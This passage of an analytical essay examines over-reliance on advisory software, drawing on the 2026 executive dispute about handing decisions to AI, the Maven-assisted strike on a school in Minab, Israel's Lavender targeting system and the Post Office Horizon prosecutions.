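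Programmers can also learn when to trust a system more easily than most people, because bad code often fails within minutes. A caseworker who follows a maltreatment score may never find out that it was wrong, and her reliance could grow just as fast as a programmer's without the same evidence to justify it.

### The dispute of November 2026

AI executives have also argued in public about what people should hand over to AI in future. On 25 November 2026, Mills (2026) cited anonymous sources in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, an article for the news site Axios, reporting that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. She also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical,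 safety-critical cases". He had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they decided less well.

The argument for handing decisions to AI resembles the one for self-driving cars. Supporters think that refusing to use a system is irrational, or even unethical, once it demonstrably prevents more deaths than people do. Critics told Axios that this is a slippery slope towards giving up free will. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

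Amodei answered the same day. Castro (2026) reports in the Newsweek article *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. He said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He also said Axios had blurred the difference between AI governing society and AI completing a task such as driving a car or designing a drug. He accused unnamed rivals of using phrases like "AI should be just a tool" for commercial and political positioning, without substantially changing what they build.

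Axios stood by its report. Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with Amodei.

Amodei, Wang and Altman all publicly reject handing society over to AI, so their stated positions are closer than the quarrel makes them seem. But all three work for companies that sell or develop increasingly capable AI, so their statements are weak evidence of how much control people will keep.

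Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is useful, but advisory systems can blur it. Scoring one report of child maltreatment is a task. But if caseworkers across a county follow the score in nearly every case, its weightings largely determine which families the state investigates, which is a matter of governing. The county could reach that point through thousands of separate decisions to accept the advice, without any official or voter choosing to hand over the policy.

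## Case reports from war and from criminal prosecution

Usage records can show that caseworkers accept a score 95% of the time, but not what happened to any one family as a result. Case reports follow a single piece of advice to its consequences. Doctors write similar reports when a patient reacts unexpectedly to a drug. A good one shows that a path to harm exists and describes its steps, but not how common the reaction is or how the patient would have done without the drug.

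Press reports about AI in war have the same limits. They also rely heavily on anonymous officials, who may care about who gets blamed.

### What Maven does

Palantir makes targeting software for the US military called the Maven Smart System. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how the system combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. Commanders can have it list targets of a given kind, such as missile batteries, and rank them by importance. It also proposes which unit should attack, from what direction and with which weapons. Anthropic's Claude became part of the system in late 2024. Claude scans and summarises documents, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026).

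Maven is an advisory system in the sense used here, because a person selects the target and the plan of attack, and Maven itself doesn't fire weapons. The military insists that people will always make the final decision on what to shoot. However, the advice and the order are only a few clicks apart. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, praised Maven for letting commanders do in one program what used to take eight or nine.

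O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help in the first 24 hours of their war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck by American forces in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. The first day's pace was about one target every 86 seconds. This figure doesn't measure how long anyone spent reviewing each target, because many people worked in parallel and had chosen some of the targets long before.

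### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. Airwars, a group that investigates civilian deaths in airstrikes, has identified at least 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. Iranian state media put the toll at 182.

The school stood on land that had once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard base. The most detailed account of how it became a target comes from officials who described an unpublished Pentagon review to Bloomberg in September. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a newsletter article hostile to the Trump administration, summarises Bloomberg's report. Its headline overstates the finding, because the article itself lists AI as one cause among several:

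1. By 2017, walls and separate entrances had cut the school off from the base. A satellite image from 2018 shows painted walls and a football pitch, but American databases still listed the site as military.
2. In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main intelligence database.
3. The Pentagon later cut the staff who work on preventing civilian deaths by about 90%. The team for the region that includes Iran went from ten people to one, and nobody from it reviewed the site.
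4. Commanders ordered a very large attack at short notice. With Maven, staff prepared in minutes target lists that had once taken hours.
5. Some of the staff expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence. It did not flag the school.

So the explanations in the press (outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI) could all be true. "Ignored" may be unfair to the people who chose the targets, since the analyst's note apparently never reached them. The last step looks like an error of omission, since those staff were apparently reassured when Maven gave no warning.

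Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blame people. They say the compound was probably on a list of targets that Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had built over decades. Albergotti thinks AI would probably not have made this mistake, because comparing old and new satellite images, or even searching the internet, could have revealed the school.

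That wasn't true of the AI system in use, though it may be true of another. By Albergotti's own account, the military's image-comparison software normally examines a target like this only after a human reviewer notices something odd. A reviewer who had only the old information would have had little reason to suspect an error and request the check that could have caught it.

A later report seems to give Maven a larger role. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg found that Maven had recommended the site. This is compatible with Albergotti's account, because software that draws on a faulty list will recommend whatever is on it. The source of the error matters for blame. If analysts had put the school on the list years earlier, Maven passed on their mistake, and the military might have bombed the school without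 Maven.

According to Pentagon data first reported in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time and human analysts 84%. These figures are easy to apply wrongly to Minab, because they are old and measure how well the software recognises things in images. On most accounts, the fault in Minab was in a database entry, and nobody misread an image.

### Who accepts responsibility

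Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers missed. Erfan treats this as close to an admission. The new function shows that such a check was feasible, but companies often improve a product after an accident they didn't cause, and American courts generally don't accept a later repair as proof that the original was defective. Whether Palantir should have included the check from the start depends partly on what the military had asked for. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries don't get features that protect civilians because they rarely ask for them.

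Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision, The Next Web reported. He also said he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that a chatbot such as Claude apparently had no decisive part in choosing the target. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision.

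They are probably right, but this settles less than it seems to. Every explanation of the strike is consistent with a human having approved it. If the approving officer saw a file describing a naval base, she made the decision without the one fact that would have changed it. Klare reports that the Pentagon barred Anthropic from military work after the company refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Anthropic's refusal on weapons applied to systems that act on their own, and would not have ruled out a strike like the one in Minab.

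The Pentagon has said very little. An official told CNN, in a report carried by the broadcaster KEYT, that investigators had submitted their findings to Central Command in April and that the delay since was due to failures going back years. In May the head of Central Command said the inquiry was nearly over. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that members of Congress asked for the results in July. The Pentagon had not released them by 26 November. Until it does, the five steps above rest on what officials told reporters, and outsiders cannot check how much weight the investigators gave to each.

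The case also doesn't give an error rate, because the school was one of 13,000 targets and nobody has published a count of how many others were mistakes. It doesn't show whether Maven made such mistakes more common, either. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, recalls an American strike in 2015 that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in Afghanistan. She also cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification had caused half of the cases of civilian harm there.

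### Lavender

An earlier case involves Lavender, software that the Israeli army used in Gaza to rate people rather than places. The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported on it in +972 Magazine and Local Call in April 2024. Six anonymous intelligence officers told him that it scored residents on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and that early in the war it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

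One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving it, mainly to check that the person was a man. At that speed, one reviewer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. The officers also said the army had checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found the system right about 90% of the time. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were wrongly marked, and checking their sex would have caught only the women among them.

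The army denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, called its information systems "merely tools for analysts", and said that analysts must examine each target independently. The army's and the officers' accounts could both be partly true, since officers under pressure may not carry out the examination that the rules require. The officers' testimony is detailed, but outsiders can't inspect the system or find out how many officers spent 20 seconds on each target, as one of them reported doing.

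### Horizon

The British Post Office's Horizon system was accounting software that contained no AI and made no recommendations. The company now called Fujitsu built it, and the Post Office began installing it in its branches in 1999. Horizon recorded each sale and payment and calculated how much cash a branch should hold. If the till held less, the Post Office generally made the sub-postmaster, the self-employed person running the branch, pay the shortfall.

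Some of the shortfalls never existed. The High Court's 2019 judgment in *Bates v Post Office* describes a fault discovered in 2015 at Dalmellington in Scotland. The screen froze while a branch was recording a delivery of £8,000, and each time the user pressed a key again, Horizon recorded the same delivery again. It recorded £32,000 in total, so £24,000 appeared to be missing. The court also found that Fujitsu's staff could change a branch's accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster knowing.

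Courts relied on such figures to convict hundreds of people of theft, fraud or false accounting, and the Post Office itself had prosecuted many of them. Seema Misra was pregnant when a judge sent her to prison in 2010 for a theft of about £74,000 that she had not committed. The public inquiry under Sir Wyn Williams published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. It found that some Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the original version of Horizon could produce errors, yet the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". It also recorded that families attributed at least 13 suicides to Horizon.

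Ordinary institutions eventually corrected this. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and in 2024 Parliament took the very unusual step of quashing most of the rest by statute. By then, many of those convicted had lived with a criminal record for more than ten years.

### The presumption that computers work

English law made the prosecutions easier. A 1984 statute had required prosecutors who relied on a computer record to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament ended this requirement in 1999, after the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, thought it burdensome and recommended repeal. Courts then applied an older presumption, used for machines such as clocks and traffic lights, that a device worked properly unless someone produced evidence that it didn't.

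In theory, a defendant could produce such evidence, and the prosecution would then have to prove that the system was reliable. But the evidence was in Fujitsu's error logs, which sub-postmasters couldn't see. Misra's lawyers repeatedly asked for more of Horizon's records before her trial but didn't get what they needed.

The presumption also encourages a statistical mistake. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 branches each close their accounts monthly, which makes 120,000 sets of accounts a year, and that the software wrongly creates a large shortfall in one set out of 2,000. The software is then free of this fault 99.95% of the time, which sounds reliable, but it still produces 60 false shortfalls a year. If sub-postmasters steal enough to cause another 60, half of the people under investigation are innocent. A court that is told only the 99.95% figure will convict nearly all of those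 investigated.

In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice opened a consultation, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, on changing the rule. It suggested excluding routine material such as text messages and photographs from any reform, because having to prove that every phone works would slow down most trials. Unless Parliament changes the rule, defendants will still have to find a reason to doubt a machine they usually can't examine. This will be harder if the machine is a model whose developers can't explain a particular output.

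### What AI changed

In both the Minab and Post Office cases, an organisation relied on a false record, someone had noted the problem where the decision-makers didn't look, and the people harmed had no chance to correct it. These failures don't require AI, or even a recommendation. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. O'Connor notes that investigators blamed an overwhelmed crew. Crootof blames automation bias, saying that the ship's computer had displayed the airliner as a fighter jet and that the crew trusted the display despite contradictory data.

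Maven differs from Horizon most in its speed. Horizon shows that taking time does not guarantee a proper check, since each prosecution lasted months and went through lawyers and a court. But greater speed lets more damage happen before anyone finds the cause. KEYT reports that about a week passed before evidence began to emerge that outdated intelligence had contributed to the strike. At the campaign's average pace, American forces would have hit about 2,400 targets in that week, all chosen before anyone could have applied the lesson.

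The problem of scale is also partly an old one, since Horizon was ordinary software and kept the books of thousands of Post Office branches. But Horizon only produced figures, and investigators still had to build a case against each sub-postmaster. Lavender reportedly marked 37,000 people as suspects, so human effort no longer limited how many people the army could accuse.

Opacity has two causes, and only one is specific to AI. Horizon was opaque mostly because the Post Office and Fujitsu withheld their records. Once the High Court obtained the error logs, experts could trace faults like the one at Dalmellington. With a system that has learned its ratings from data, even full access may not explain why it rated one man as a militant. Poor record-keeping can make this worse. Airwars has examined American strikes from February 2024. A Central Command official said at the time that Maven's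 algorithms had helped identify their targets. The military says it can't tell whether particular strikes relied on machine learning, a gap that keeping a log would fix without any advance in AI research.

Other simple remedies include connecting the database that held the analyst's note to the one the Pentagon's targeting staff use, and having people check targets for signs of civilian use before an attack. The Pentagon had begun to do such checks in 2022, when, Crootof writes, it adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm and then hired about 166 people to carry it out. It had mostly abolished those jobs by the time of the strike on Minab.
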